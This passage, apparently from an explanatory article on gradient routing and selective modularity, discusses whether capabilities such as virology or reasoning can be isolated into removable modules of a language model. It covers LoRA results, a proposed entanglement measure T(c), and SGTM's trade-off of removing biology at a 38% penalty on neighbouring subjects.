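LoRA's success supports this interpretation. Its core had finished training before the adapter was trained on any virology papers, yet the adapter could learn virology nearly as well as an unrestricted model. Virology can therefore build on general knowledge without changing it. Separation is easy in this direction because the prerequisites stay in the core and only the advanced skill goes into the module.

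Many other skills depend on reasoning, and it has no clear boundary in the data that a developer could label. A reasoning module would have to run on much of the training text, while the core learned everything else without also learning to reason. If this separation worked, turning the module off might also disable virology and cybersecurity. The experiments with GRAM and SGTM didn't test anything like this, so the low costs they found can't be assumed to hold for general skills.

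### Are there fundamental limits?

One of the main questions in *Selective modularity*, a research agenda from about 2025 by two members of the gradient-routing team, is when certain capabilities can be separated from others at all. The agenda acknowledges that the kinds of structure that would make models safer may prove "prohibitively costly" in terms of how well a model can fit its training data. But it also gives a reason for hope, since human expertise can be surprisingly narrow. A pure mathematician, for example, may struggle to learn Python.

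The agenda suggests measuring entanglement by the lowest loss a model can reach on one task while remaining incapable of another. For tasks A and B, this could be written as

$$T(c) = \min_{\theta} \big\{\, L_A(\theta) \;:\; L_B^{\text{retrained}}(\theta) \ge c \,\big\},$$

where $L_B^{\text{retrained}}$ is the loss on B after somebody has tried to reteach it with a fixed amount of data. The retraining rules out models that have merely suppressed B. If $T(c)$ is no higher than the best possible loss on A, the tasks can be separated for free. If it rises steeply with $c$, they can't.

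Experiments can only put an upper limit on the unavoidable penalty for assigning capabilities to modules during training. SGTM removed nearly all biology from a small Wikipedia model with a 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects, but a better method might reduce that, just as SGTM improved on the original version of gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues think some losses are unavoidable when two capabilities depend on the same knowledge, and claim only that routing may achieve a better trade-off. Proving that a loss is unavoidable would take an argument that covers every possible method, and the agenda leaves that problem open.
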